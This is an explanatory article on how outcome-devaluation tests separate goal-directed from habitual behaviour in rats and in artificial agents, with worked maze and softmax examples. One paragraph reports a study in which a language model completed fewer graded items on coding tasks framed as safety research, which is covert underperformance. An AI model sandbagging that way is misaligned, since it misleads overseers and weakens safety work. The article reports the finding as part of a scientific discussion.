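# Confounds in interpreting devaluation and revaluation results from artificial agents

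## How a devaluation test works and two ways it can mislead

A devaluation test is an experiment to find out whether an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) performs an action because of its outcome, the specific event the action produces. The experimenter first trains the agent to perform an action that produces an outcome such as the arrival of a food pellet. The experimenter then makes that outcome less valuable, without letting the agent experience the action leading to the devalued outcome, and observes whether the agent stops performing the action. Psychologists developed the method on rats in the early 1980s. Machine-learning researchers now run related tests on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from numerical rewards by trial and error, and on agents built from language models.

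A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might do so because past reward has stamped in the movement, which is Edward Thorndike's law of effect, or because it uses what Edward Tolman called a cognitive map to plan its way to the food. Ordinary training can't distinguish these explanations because both predict that the rat will press. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) point out that the law of effect, unlike planning with a cognitive map, predicts no fall in pressing if the food becomes repulsive while the lever is away, because illness never followed a press.

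### The experiment with rats

The classic experiment has three phases. First, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and devalues the pellets by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill, until the rat develops an aversion to them. (Letting the rat eat pellets until it is full also works temporarily.) Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts presses. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the usual comparison with a control group, which receives the same pellets and injections but on separate days, and so still values the food. The test measures the difference in presses between the two groups.

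*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a devaluation test that uses satiety. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to fill up on the flavour of nutrition drink it had earned in training, and before another it filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

The test phase is an extinction test, in which the lever is present but no food arrives. The inference depends on this, because if pellets did arrive, a rat that presses purely from habit would taste one, recoil and press less, having learned something new about pressing during the test. Its record would then resemble that of a rat that held back because it remembered which food the lever gave. Without pellets, the rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining what it learned in two separate phases, that the lever gives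 pellets and that pellets are now bad.

One drawback of withholding food during the test is that pressing declines in every group, so the gap between groups is often widest early on. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022), in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, warn that researchers can unintentionally bias a result by choosing how much of the test to analyse. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, had faced a more basic form of the problem. In an earlier study, a single touch of the screen had always produced a cartoon clip during training, and many children gave up almost at once when the clips stopped. The new study varied the required number of touches between one and five during training, so that children were used to touches that produced no clip.

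A rat that presses less after devaluation counts as goal-directed, because its action is controlled by its knowledge of which outcome the action brings and what that outcome is worth now. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) stress that the agent needs both pieces of knowledge and must use them in deciding whether to act. A rat that keeps pressing as before has a habit, an action that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

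### Moderate training and overtraining

How much a rat has practised may affect which of these it shows. In a 1982 study that Klossek and colleagues summarise, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500, then devalued the food and tested the rats in extinction. The 100-press group pressed less, but the 500-press group pressed as much as rats whose food had kept its value.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, offer an explanation. In their model, an action's value can be estimated by searching through its possible consequences or by using a stored estimate, and whichever estimate is less uncertain controls the action. Searching makes good use of scarce experience, so it is more reliable early in training. But each step of the search adds some error, so the stored estimate becomes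 more reliable after enough practice. Entering the food tray is the last act before eating and so requires a shorter search, which would also explain why it seems to stay sensitive to devaluation longer than pressing the lever does.

Researchers dispute how far Adams's finding extends. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) describes it as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. Yet Colwill and Rescorla found in the 1980s that rats choosing between actions for different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Bouton reports that rats trained to press a lever for pellets only during a 30-second tone still pressed less after devaluation, even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit when pressing is rewarded throughout a long session. In a follow-up, habits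 formed when every tone brought at least one pellet but not when only half did. The predictability of reward seems to have mattered more there than the amount of practice.

The evidence that overtraining produces habits is even weaker in people. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits this way and failed each time, including twice with the task from the one earlier success. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reports that three research teams could not reproduce that success. Its own experiment, with 107 students who trained for either one day or three, found no effect of training length. So Adams's result is a good starting point for rats with one lever and one food, but it is not a general law of practice. An artificial agent's failure to show it is not, by itself, odd behavior.

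### The same steps for an artificial agent

For example, an agent might move through a small maze containing a key and a locked chest. It earns 1 point for opening the chest and nothing for the key alone. In training, the agent learns to fetch the key, carry it to the chest and open the chest.

In the devaluation phase, the experimenter starts the agent beside the chest with the key already in hand, so it never fetches the key. The agent opens the chest and gets 0 points, and this repeats until it has learned the new value. For the test, the experimenter returns the agent to the start of the maze and switches learning off by freezing the numbers that training adjusts. Each run ends when the agent reaches the chest, before the agent can open it. The experimenter measures how often the agent fetches the key. Opening the chest would be a poor measure because the devaluation phase retrained that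 action directly.

People run such tests on AI systems to see whether an agent still pursues a means once its end is worthless. An agent that collects keys only to open chests should stop collecting them when chests lose their value, while an agent that has come to treat keys as ends will continue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding them only for opening chests, and then moved them to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the surplus keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and shifts from 3 keys and 10 chests to 10 keys and 3 chests, because a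 preference for keys leads to long, wasteful detours only where keys are plentiful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an AI assistant that infers a person's goals from their choices, and shows with a simple example that mistaking means for ends can, in some environments, produce highly undesirable behaviour.

None of these is a devaluation test, because the chests never lost their value. A newer experiment with a language model comes close but isn't one either. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. With the door gone and the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards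 the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs, compared with about half if it had split evenly between the routes. The model seems drawn to keys as such. But the change made the key useless without changing the value of the goal, and the model had no training phase in these mazes in which to learn what a key brings. A devaluation test would keep the door and make the goal worthless.

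### Two predictions in symbols

Write s for the situation and a for the action. One kind of agent stores a single number, Q(s,a), for how much reward it expects after taking action a in situation s. Researchers call this a cached value. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard rule for learning it, known as Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

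Here r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the situation the action led to, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and η sets how far each experience moves the estimate. In its basic form, the rule changes Q(s,a) only when the agent takes action a in situation s. Until the agent does so again, the estimate stays the same, whatever the agent has learned elsewhere. The estimate also does not record which outcome it came from, so a change in that outcome's worth cannot directly alter it.

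The other kind of agent works the value out when it needs it:

value(s,a) = Σ P(o|s,a) · w(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, where P(o|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to outcome o, and w(o) is that outcome's current worth. If w(o) changes, the action's value changes at once, without the agent having to try the action again.

In a numerical version of the maze, fetching the key leads to an opened chest nine times in ten, waiting at the start reliably earns 0.2, and γ is 1. During training, both kinds of agent value fetching at 0.9, so both fetch. The chest's reward then drops from 1 to 0. The agent that computes its values now values fetching at 0.9 × 0 = 0 and waits, while the agent that caches them still values fetching at 0.9 and fetches.

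The example also shows why an artificial agent needs more than an extinction test. Suppose learning stays on during the test, and the caching agent fetches the key and arrives at the chest. It receives nothing, but it learned during devaluation that this situation has a value of 0, so the rule moves the value of fetching towards 0. With η at one half, the value falls from 0.9 to 0.45, then to 0.225, then to about 0.11, and after three trips the agent prefers to wait, even though no chest has opened. A control agent, for which an opened chest is still worth 1, would go on fetching, so the experimenter would see the same difference that is supposed to show knowledge of outcomes. Freezing the agent's learned values during the test removes the problem.

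Some existing tests deliberately let the agent keep learning. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test for reinforcement-learning agents modelled on work with rodents and humans, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) revised it. In the version that *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes, one end point gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The experimenters then reduce the reward of 4 to 1 and let the agent gather new experience only near that end point. An agent that adapts should now head for the other end point from everywhere. The 2022 revision scores the agent in a further training phase by how far it falls short of the best possible performance. This measures adaptation well, but *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity* concludes that a perfect score is little evidence of whether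 the method is model-based.

Model-based means choosing actions by predicting their results with a model of the environment, and model-free means choosing by stored values or action tendencies, without predicting results. Either term can describe the training algorithm or the trained policy, which is the rule for choosing actions that training produces. The basic Q-learner in the maze is model-free in both respects, but in other agents the algorithm and the policy can differ. A devaluation test with learning switched off measures only the trained policy.

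### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when an agent performs the action less after devaluation even though it isn't using knowledge of the action's outcome. One example is the caching agent that learned during the test. Another would be a rat that does less of everything because it still feels ill from the injection.

In a false negative, by contrast, the action persists even though the agent knows its outcome and can use that knowledge. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that false negatives account for many supposed habits in people. Earlier studies had devalued a snack by letting participants eat their fill. But participants knew they wouldn't have to eat their winnings immediately, so some may have kept pressing to have food for later, which is goal-directed behavior. The researchers replaced snacks with money and made the devalued outcome cost the participant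 something. Apparent habits became much rarer, and those that remained were more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked badly. A reanalysis of two of the earlier datasets found the same link. The link is a correlation, and the reanalysis was not part of the preregistered plan, but the link is consistent with the drop in apparent habits when the devaluation improved.

| Error | Confound | In the key-and-chest agent |
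|---|---|---|
| False positive | Global motivational decline (a fall in all activity) | The agent moves less, so it fetches less |
| False positive | Generalization decrement (learned behaviour weakens because the test situation differs from training) | The test maze looks unfamiliar and the learned route breaks down |
| False positive | Learning during the test | The cached value of fetching falls trip by trip |
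| False positive | Replay of stored experience between phases | Old memories of fetching, replayed after devaluation, lower its cached value |
| False negative | Weak or unlearned devaluation | The agent still assigns the chest some worth |
| False negative | Exploration | The agent fetches the key to see what happens |
| False negative | Faulty planning | The agent predicts the worthless chest but fails to act on the prediction |
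| False negative | Too few runs, or a badly chosen stretch of the test | A real drop disappears in the noise |

Researchers have remedies for several of these problems. One is a choice test, in which two actions that lead to different outcomes are available at once. Another is a consumption test, which separately checks whether the agent still takes the outcome when it is freely available.

Persistence can also have a cause that fits neither error. Watson and colleagues object to treating every action that is not goal-directed as a habit, since the subject may be confused or may never have learned what the action brings. An agent that reached the chest by luck during training, and never connected the chest with the key, will fetch or ignore the key for reasons unrelated to the chest's value. If it keeps fetching the key, the experimenter can correctly conclude that it makes no use of outcome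 knowledge, but the test does not show that it has a habit.

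## General loss of motivation and the two-outcome choice test

When an agent performs an action less often after devaluation, the result is no easier to interpret than when the action persists. Suppose the agent in the key-and-chest maze fetches the key in 90% of runs before the chest loses its value and in 40% afterwards. It may have worked out that the key no longer leads to anything worth having, or it may be doing less of everything. A test that records only one action cannot distinguish knowledge of the outcome from a general loss of motivation.

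### Full rats press less for any food

Devaluation by satiety is especially prone to this confusion, because an animal that has eaten its fill of one food is less hungry for others too. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022) show how large this effect can be in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*. They taught 24 hungry rats that a sound signalled one kind of food pellet, and separately trained them to press a lever for a second kind. Before the test, eight rats ate the signalled pellets for an hour, eight ate a third kind not used in training, and eight had no meal.

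None of the rats filled up on the pellets that the lever had earned, yet both groups that had eaten pressed the lever far less than the group that hadn't, whichever pellets they had eaten. They also put their heads into the food tray less often. In a later consumption test, the rats ate more of a food they had not just filled up on, so they could tell the foods apart. If the experimenters had fed some rats the earned pellets and compared them with the unfed group, they could easily have mistaken the effect of a full stomach for evidence that the rats knew which food the lever earned.

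Ordinary chow can have the same effect. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), eight rats pressed a lever for pellets, had a 30-minute break with pellets, chow or no food, and then pressed again. Pressing fell after either meal but not after the break without food.

Researchers who use a single lever can reduce the problem by feeding the control animals too. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, Jackson, Houston and colleagues (2026) gave mice an hour with either the pellets they had earned or their home-cage grain food, then tested them for five minutes without food. They repeated this with the other food the next day. Ordinary laboratory mice did not press reliably less after the pellets than after the grain (p = 0.17), but mice of the BTBR strain did (p = 0.032).

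Comparing full animals with other full animals is a clear improvement, but it works only if the two meals are equally filling. The rats in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* took in more calories from pellets than from chow. If mice did the same, they would be fuller after eating the earned pellets than after eating chow, and so might press less regardless of what the lever produced. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports no difference between conditions in how much the mice drank before each test, which largely removes this concern for that study.

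Experimenters can also devalue the food with illness, which leaves the animal hungry. Lingawi and colleagues point out that satiety severely reduced their rats' pressing, whereas an earlier study that used illness found little or no effect on the general rate of pressing. However, illness may have lingering effects of its own, and some animals keep pressing a little even for a food that has made them sick.

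### Artificial agents that do less of everything

Artificial agents don't get full, but they can stop behaving usefully for reasons unrelated to any particular outcome. One example in reinforcement learning is policy collapse, in which the agent settles into inactive or repetitive behaviour that earns far less than it could. In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) produced policy collapse in a 20-by-20 grid with a 5-by-5 trap in the middle. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost points for every action inside the trap. A deep Q-network, a Q-learner that stores its values in a neural network, almost never reached the goal in any of 10 training runs. Once in the trap, it stayed there for nearly all of the 500 steps allowed per episode.

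Shahid's explanation is that repeated penalties lower the network's estimates for every action in the trap, including the ones that lead out. A second agent, which earned extra reward for encountering surprises, did no better, because the trap penalized it the same way every time and soon stopped being surprising.

A devaluation phase might cause something similar. An agent that repeatedly opens chests for nothing, or for a penalty, learns from a long run of bad results. If one network stores all its values, the lower estimates may spread to actions that have nothing to do with chests, and the agent will then fetch fewer keys in the test. Freezing the network for the test doesn't prevent this, because the estimates have already changed. Shahid's collapsed agents still failed every time when Shahid froze their policies and placed them in two new kinds of trap.

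A general loss of motivation can also be hard to spot. Shahid's agents could only move up, down, left or right, so a collapsed agent went round in a loop when it might otherwise have stood still. Judged by its step count, it would have seemed fully active. A better measure counts actions that accomplish something, such as picking up an object or entering a new room.

Episodes that end early cause a related problem. Suppose the maze has an exit, and the agent leaves through it in 10% of runs before devaluation and 60% afterwards. When it stays, it fetches the key 90% of the time, both before and after. Over all runs, fetching drops from 81% to 36%, but only because the agent leaves more often. It may have learned to leave because the devaluation phase consisted of short, unrewarding episodes. A time limit or a fatal hazard would distort the count in the same way, so the experimenter should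 record how each run ended and whether the agent had a chance to fetch the key.

A language model's effort can depend on how its task is described. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, against about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. This matters for devaluation because the experimenter may devalue an outcome simply by telling the model that it is no longer needed. A model that reads "nobody needs the report any more" might search less, write less and make fewer tool calls of every kind, whether or not it has worked out which steps the report depended on.

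### Two actions and two outcomes

The standard control, specific-outcome devaluation, gives the agent a second action that earns a second outcome, and then devalues only one of the outcomes. The agent then takes a choice test in extinction. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) explain in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that the second action controls for the general effects of both devaluation and extinction on motivation.

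An agent that has only lost motivation should perform both actions less. An agent that relies on cached values has no reason to favour either action, because neither has produced the devalued outcome since the devaluation. But an agent that uses knowledge of which action leads to which outcome should avoid the action that leads to the devalued outcome and keep performing the other.

To apply this to the maze, the experimenter could add a torch that lights a beacon. During training, opening the chest and lighting the beacon each earn 1 point. The experimenter then devalues the chest as before and gives the agent a similar number of runs beside the beacon, which still earns 1 point. For the test, the agent returns to the start, with the key and the torch equally close and learning switched off. The main measure is the key's share of the objects the agent fetches. The separate counts for the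 key and the torch also matter, because the share alone would not show whether the agent had almost stopped fetching objects.

The agent may also have preferences unrelated to devaluation. It might tend to turn left, or find chests easier to open than beacons are to light. Experimenters handle this by counterbalancing, or varying the arrangement so that such preferences cancel out across the whole experiment. Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, trained rats to press one lever for lemon-flavoured sucrose and another for peppermint-flavoured maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate. They varied which lever earned which liquid, and tested every rat after it had filled up on one liquid and again after it had filled up on the other, giving four combinations of lever assignment and devalued liquid.

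| Left lever earned | Right lever earned | Devalued liquid | Lever the rat should press less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sucrose | Maltodextrin | Sucrose | Left |
| Sucrose | Maltodextrin | Maltodextrin | Right |
| Maltodextrin | Sucrose | Sucrose | Right |
| Maltodextrin | Sucrose | Maltodextrin | Left |

Each lever and each liquid is the devalued one in half of the combinations. A preference for the left lever therefore raises the count for the devalued lever in two combinations and lowers it in the other two. This counterbalancing was useful because the rats drank slightly more sucrose than maltodextrin when they had free access. Without it, a difference in fullness or liking could have been mistaken for an effect of devaluation.

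Counterbalancing is easier with artificial agents. The experimenter can save a trained agent, devalue the chest for one copy and the beacon for another, and test both from the same starting point. Rats have to take the tests one after another, and Panayi and Killcross found that the rats responded less overall in the second test. In a simulated maze, the experimenter can also make the key light the beacon for half of the agents. But copies of one agent share all its quirks, so the experiment still needs several agents, each trained separately from the beginning.

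### What the second lever reveals in rats

An experiment on brain circuits shows why including the second action is useful. Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, trained 19 rats for ten sessions to press two levers for two different foods. Each rat had one small lesion in the orbitofrontal cortex and another in a part of the thalamus that connects to it. In ten rats, the lesions were in opposite hemispheres, which disrupts communication between the two regions on both sides of the brain. In the other nine, the controls, both lesions were in the same hemisphere, so the connection on the other side still worked.

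The rats then filled up on one of the foods and took a choice test. Both groups clearly preferred the lever that had earned the other food (F(1,17) = 29.2, p < 0.0001). F compares the difference between the levers with the variation among the rats, so a larger F means a clearer difference. Next, the researchers swapped the foods between the levers, trained the rats for five more sessions and repeated the test.

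The controls adjusted to the swap and again favoured the lever for the food they had not filled up on (F(1,8) = 11.3, p = 0.0099). The ten rats with the disrupted circuit showed no reliable preference (F < 1) and pressed less on both levers. Yet when they could eat freely, they ate far more of the food they had not filled up on (F(1,9) = 117.3, p < 0.0001). The devaluation had worked, but these rats could not use it to choose between the levers. With only one lever, the reduced pressing might have looked goal-directed.

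If the rats had failed to notice the swap, they would have followed the original pairings in the choice test and avoided the wrong lever, but they did not. Fresno and colleagues suggest that the rats could not keep the old and new pairings apart or had not finished learning the new ones.

An equal fall in both actions does not show that an agent lacks knowledge, though. In another of their experiments, Lingawi and colleagues let 16 rats fill up on both of the foods they had earned by pressing two levers, and the rats pressed much less overall. Rats that knew which food each lever delivered would have done the same. When the researchers let a different 16 rats fill up on only one of the foods, total pressing again fell sharply, but most of the fall was on the lever for that food. Those rats may well have lost some motivation in general as well as responding to the particular food, and the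 second lever made it possible to see both effects.

### One lever or two

Panayi and Killcross ran nearly the same satiety experiment with both kinds of test. In the first version, 16 rats had both levers during nine minutes of extinction, and they pressed the lever for the devalued liquid much less than the other lever (F(1,15) = 31.63, p < 0.001). In the second version, only one lever was present at a time, and each of the 14 rats in the analysis had four tests, one for each pairing of lever and devalued liquid.

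The effect was much weaker with a single lever. Rats pressed less for the devalued liquid during the first three minutes (p = 0.042), but there was no reliable difference in the second three minutes (p = 0.21) or the third (p = 0.44). Over all nine minutes, the effect of devaluation was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.074). The difference between the single-lever and choice results is large, though the comparison is informal because they come from separate experiments with different rats.

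General satiety can't easily explain the early difference in the single-lever version, because the rats had filled up on one liquid or the other before every test. A single-lever test with a good control meal can therefore detect a specific effect, though it is less sensitive.

Panayi and Killcross suggest two reasons why the choice test is more sensitive. A rat may respond more strongly to a difference in value when it faces both options together. The levers also compete for the rat's time, because a rat pressing one cannot press the other. This competition means that the difference in pressing between the levers does not directly measure how much the outcome's value has changed.

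### A worked example with three options

The following example shows the same logic in numbers. An agent can perform action A, perform action B or do nothing. Doing nothing is worth 0. The agent chooses by a softmax rule, which gives options with higher values a higher probability without always picking the best:

P(A) = e^(2·v(A)) / (e^(2·v(A)) + e^(2·v(B)) + e^0)

Here v(A) and v(B) are the current values of the two actions, and e is Euler's number (about 2.718). The 2 is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. With an inverse temperature of 0 the agent would choose at random, and with a very high one it would almost always choose the better action.

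After training, A and B are each worth 1. Since e² is about 7.39, P(A) is 7.39 / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1), or 0.47. The table compares this with P(A) after both actions lose their worth and after only A does.

| Situation | P(A) | P(B) | P(nothing) | A's share of A plus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both worth 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Both fall to 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Only A falls to 0 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

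P(A) falls in both of the last two rows, but A's share falls only when A alone loses its worth. Without B, the two cases would be impossible to tell apart, because the agent would choose A with probability 0.88 while A was worth 1 and 0.50 once it was worth 0, whatever had made A lose its worth.

B's probability also rises in the last row, from 0.47 to 0.79, although its worth has not changed. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so whatever A loses goes to the other options. This is a simple form of the competition between levers, so an experimenter shouldn't take this rise as evidence that the agent now values B's outcome more.

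The value of doing nothing cancels out of the share, which depends only on the difference between the two actions:

A's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−2·(v(A) − v(B))))

If a general loss of motivation subtracts the same amount from the values of both options, their difference and each option's share of choices stay the same. But the loss might instead reduce both values in proportion. Suppose option A starts at 1 and option B at 0.5, which gives A a 0.73 share of choices. If both values halve, so does their difference, and A's share drops to 0.62. An experimenter who had devalued A's outcome might mistake this drop for a specific effect of devaluation, although the agent used no knowledge of outcomes.

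Counterbalancing solves this problem. In the agents for which B's outcome is the devalued one, the same decline raises B's share from 0.27 to 0.38, so the average share of the devalued action is 0.50 both before and after the decline. Choosing two outcomes of roughly equal worth is still wise, because it makes individual results easier to interpret and the test less dependent on averaging.

### When there is too little activity to measure

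The share is unreliable when the agent rarely acts. Suppose that A's outcome has lost its worth and that a general decline has also taken 3 points off both actions, so that A is worth −3 and B is worth −2. A's share is still 0.12, as in the table, but the agent now does nothing about 98% of the time. It would be expected to act only about twice in 100 opportunities, which is far too few to estimate a share. This is a floor effect, in which activity is too low for a real difference to be detected.

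Low rates of pressing temporarily hid the effect of devaluation in Panayi and Killcross's first experiment. They mainly wanted to study how sounds that signal food affect pressing, so they deliberately arranged for pressing to be low before the sounds began. After about ten minutes without reward, the rats pressed both levers at similarly low rates (p = 0.705), although they had shown a strong preference earlier in the session. When the sounds began and the rats became more active, pressing rose more on the lever for the liquid that was still valuable.

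Lingawi and colleagues tried to keep their rats pressing after the animals lost interest in the original pellets and sucrose solution. For three days before the final training session of their two-lever experiments, they rewarded both levers with a third outcome, a carbohydrate solution. The method had worked in earlier research when illness devalued the food, but it made no apparent difference after satiety, and pressing still fell sharply.

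If an artificial agent makes too few choices, the experimenter can add more runs and start the test close to the point of choice. The experimenter could also remove the option of doing nothing, so that the agent must pick the key or the torch in every run. This hides any general decline in motivation, so it works best alongside a version that leaves the agent free to do neither. It is also sensible to decide beforehand how many actions an agent must perform for its share to count.

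### Similar outcomes and misleading signals

The two outcomes must be different enough for the agent to tell apart. If devaluing one also lowers the value of the other, as may happen when they are similar, the agent will take both actions less often. It will then appear to have lost motivation in general, even if it has learned which action leads to which outcome.

The two outcomes should be about equally valuable, so that neither action dominates during training, but clearly distinct. Panayi and Killcross matched the calories in their two liquids but gave them different flavours. They also avoided comparing a liquid with a solid food, because devaluing a pellet might affect rats differently from devaluing a drink.

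A good way to check whether an agent can distinguish two outcomes is a consumption test, in which both are freely available and the agent should readily take one and refuse the other. In the maze, the experimenter could place the agent between the chest and the beacon with the key and torch already in hand. If the agent still treats the two alike, it has either not learned the new value or not restricted it to the right outcome, and its choice between the key and the torch at the start would be weak evidence about planning. An agent that passes may still split its choices evenly because a faulty planner can wander between two goals.

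Signals for the outcomes can interfere too. In their experiment with one devalued food, Lingawi and colleagues tested rats while playing sounds that had earlier signalled one food or the other. A sound for the devalued food still shifted the rats' choices towards the lever that had earned that food, though less strongly than a sound for the valued food shifted them towards the other lever. A signal like this could hide an agent's response to devaluation.

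Panayi and Killcross dispute this finding. In their single-lever test, a sound that signalled the devalued liquid did not selectively increase pressing for that liquid. They argue that the sound in the other team's experiment reduced pressing on the non-matching lever rather than increasing it on the matching one. They also argue that an hour of drinking can weaken a signal's ability to call the flavour to mind, separately from making the drink less appealing. The disagreement is unresolved, so it is safer to leave such signals out of a choice test. For instance, a picture of a chest beside the key might keep an agent going to the key after the chest has lost its value.

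### Attraction to the lever itself

An agent can also pass the choice test without knowing what its actions do. Some rats approach and handle a lever that signals food, even though the food arrives whether or not they touch it, a behaviour called sign-tracking. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* reports that, after extended training, such rats approached the lever less when they had filled up on the food it signalled. It also cites an experiment by Derman and colleagues in which rats' behaviour towards two levers that signalled food was clearly sensitive to devaluation after 12 sessions with each lever.

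This is a problem because pressing a lever requires approaching it. A rat might press one lever less simply because the lever reminds it of a food it no longer wants, which makes the lever less attractive. The rat would be using knowledge of which lever goes with which food, but not of what pressing does. In a choice test, its behaviour could look exactly like a goal-directed rat's.

The sign-tracking rats became more sensitive to devaluation with extended training, whereas the rats in Adams's single-lever experiment became less sensitive. A selective drop that appears only after long training might therefore be due more to attraction than to knowledge of the action's result. This evidence is weak because the effects of overtraining have proved unreliable.

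Dickinson and colleagues gave a more direct answer in *Bidirectional instrumental conditioning* (1996). They trained rats to push a single pole left for one food and right for another. After they devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it.

If the rats had merely found the pole less attractive, they should have pushed it less in both directions, because it was the same pole in the same place. The change was selective, so the rats must have connected each food with a direction of movement. A rat pushing left may stand or lean slightly differently from one pushing right, and so see or smell slightly different things, but this is a much weaker objection than the one raised by two levers in different places.

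The criticism of the levers also applies to the key and the torch. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied often went out of its way to collect keys that opened nothing, so attraction to objects is a real possibility in artificial agents. An agent with a fixed attraction to the key will keep fetching it after devaluation and look habitual, while an agent whose attraction depends on the chest's current worth will turn to the torch and look goal-directed.

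A maze version of the pole experiment would replace the two objects with a single dial. Turning it left opens the chest, and turning it right lights the beacon. The agent goes to the same place and uses the same object either way, so attraction to one of two objects can't explain which way it turns the dial. For a language-model agent, the equivalent could be a single tool with two settings that produce different results. The experimenter should vary which setting produces which result across agents, in case the model prefers one setting's name.

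### Raising an outcome's worth

An experimenter can also raise the value of one outcome. This upward revaluation is useful because a general loss of motivation cannot make an agent perform an action more often. In the softmax example, raising A's value from 1 to 2 increases P(A) from 0.47 to 0.87. If a general loss of motivation also lowers the value of both actions by 0.5, P(A) is still 0.84.

The test still needs the second action, because an agent can also become more active in general. A hungrier rat may press every lever more. The relevant evidence is a rise in both A's share, which goes from 0.50 to 0.88 in the example, and the number of times the agent performs A. A's share alone could rise because the agent performed B less often.

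However, upward revaluation does not rule out attraction. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a LessWrong post, discusses an experiment by Robinson and Berridge in which a lever signalled a squirt of extremely salty water. Rats learned to keep away from the lever. When the researchers then put the rats into a state of salt deprivation, they immediately approached and gnawed the lever, before tasting the salt in that state. The lever had only ever been a signal, so the rats were not using knowledge of what pressing it would do.

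The same post describes work by Dickinson and Balleine in which an increase in a reward's value can fail to affect behavior. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Thirst should have made the sugar water more valuable to them, but its higher value influenced their actions only after they had drunk it while thirsty.

If an agent does not take an action more often after the action's outcome becomes more valuable, it may simply not have learned the new value yet. The experimenter can teach rats the new value by letting them drink the sugar water while thirsty, with the lever and chain out of reach. In the maze, the experimenter can start the agent beside the chest with the key in hand, giving it 2 points each time it opens the chest. The experimenter should test the choice between key and torch only after the agent has clearly learned to prefer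 the chest to the beacon when both are right in front of it.

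## Changes in the test conditions

After devaluation, the experimenter has to move the agent from the chest back to the start of the maze, or from the feeding cage back to the lever, before testing it. The test also differs from training, if only because the rewards have stopped. Learned behaviour often weakens when the situation changes, an effect psychologists call generalization decrement. An agent that fetches the key less often in the test may therefore be responding to the new situation rather than to the chest's lost value.

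### A new chamber is enough to reduce pressing

In *Contextual Control of Discriminated Operant Behavior*, Bouton, Todd and León (2014) measured this effect in 32 rats whose food never lost its value. The rats learned to press a lever for pellets whenever a light was on. The researchers then tested one group in the same chamber and another in a chamber with a different smell, floor and wall pattern. Neither group received pellets during the test. The rats in the new chamber pressed much less when the light came on (F(1,30) = 21.40), and the difference was already present in the first four trials.

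Those rats had visited the second chamber only once before, so pressing may have fallen there because the chamber was unfamiliar. In a second experiment, the researchers gave four groups of rats different experience of the second chamber. Pressing still fell there when the rats knew both chambers equally well, when they had received equal amounts of food in both, and when they had learned to earn food in the second chamber by a different action. It did not fall when they had practised the same action in both.

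Letting an agent wander around the test maze beforehand therefore does not rule out a decrement. Having the agent fetch keys there during training would be safer.

### What changes for an artificial agent

Missing rewards can affect an agent's behavior only if the agent can detect them. A frozen policy whose only input is the maze cannot respond to a missing reward. But some agents also receive their latest reward as an input, and they may never have encountered a long run of zeros in training.

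The agent's observation may change too. If the experimenter paints the worthless chest grey, a network trained on brown chests may no longer process the scene properly, and the agent may wander. For a language-model agent, adding a sentence to say that chests are worthless also lengthens the prompt and moves the other instructions.

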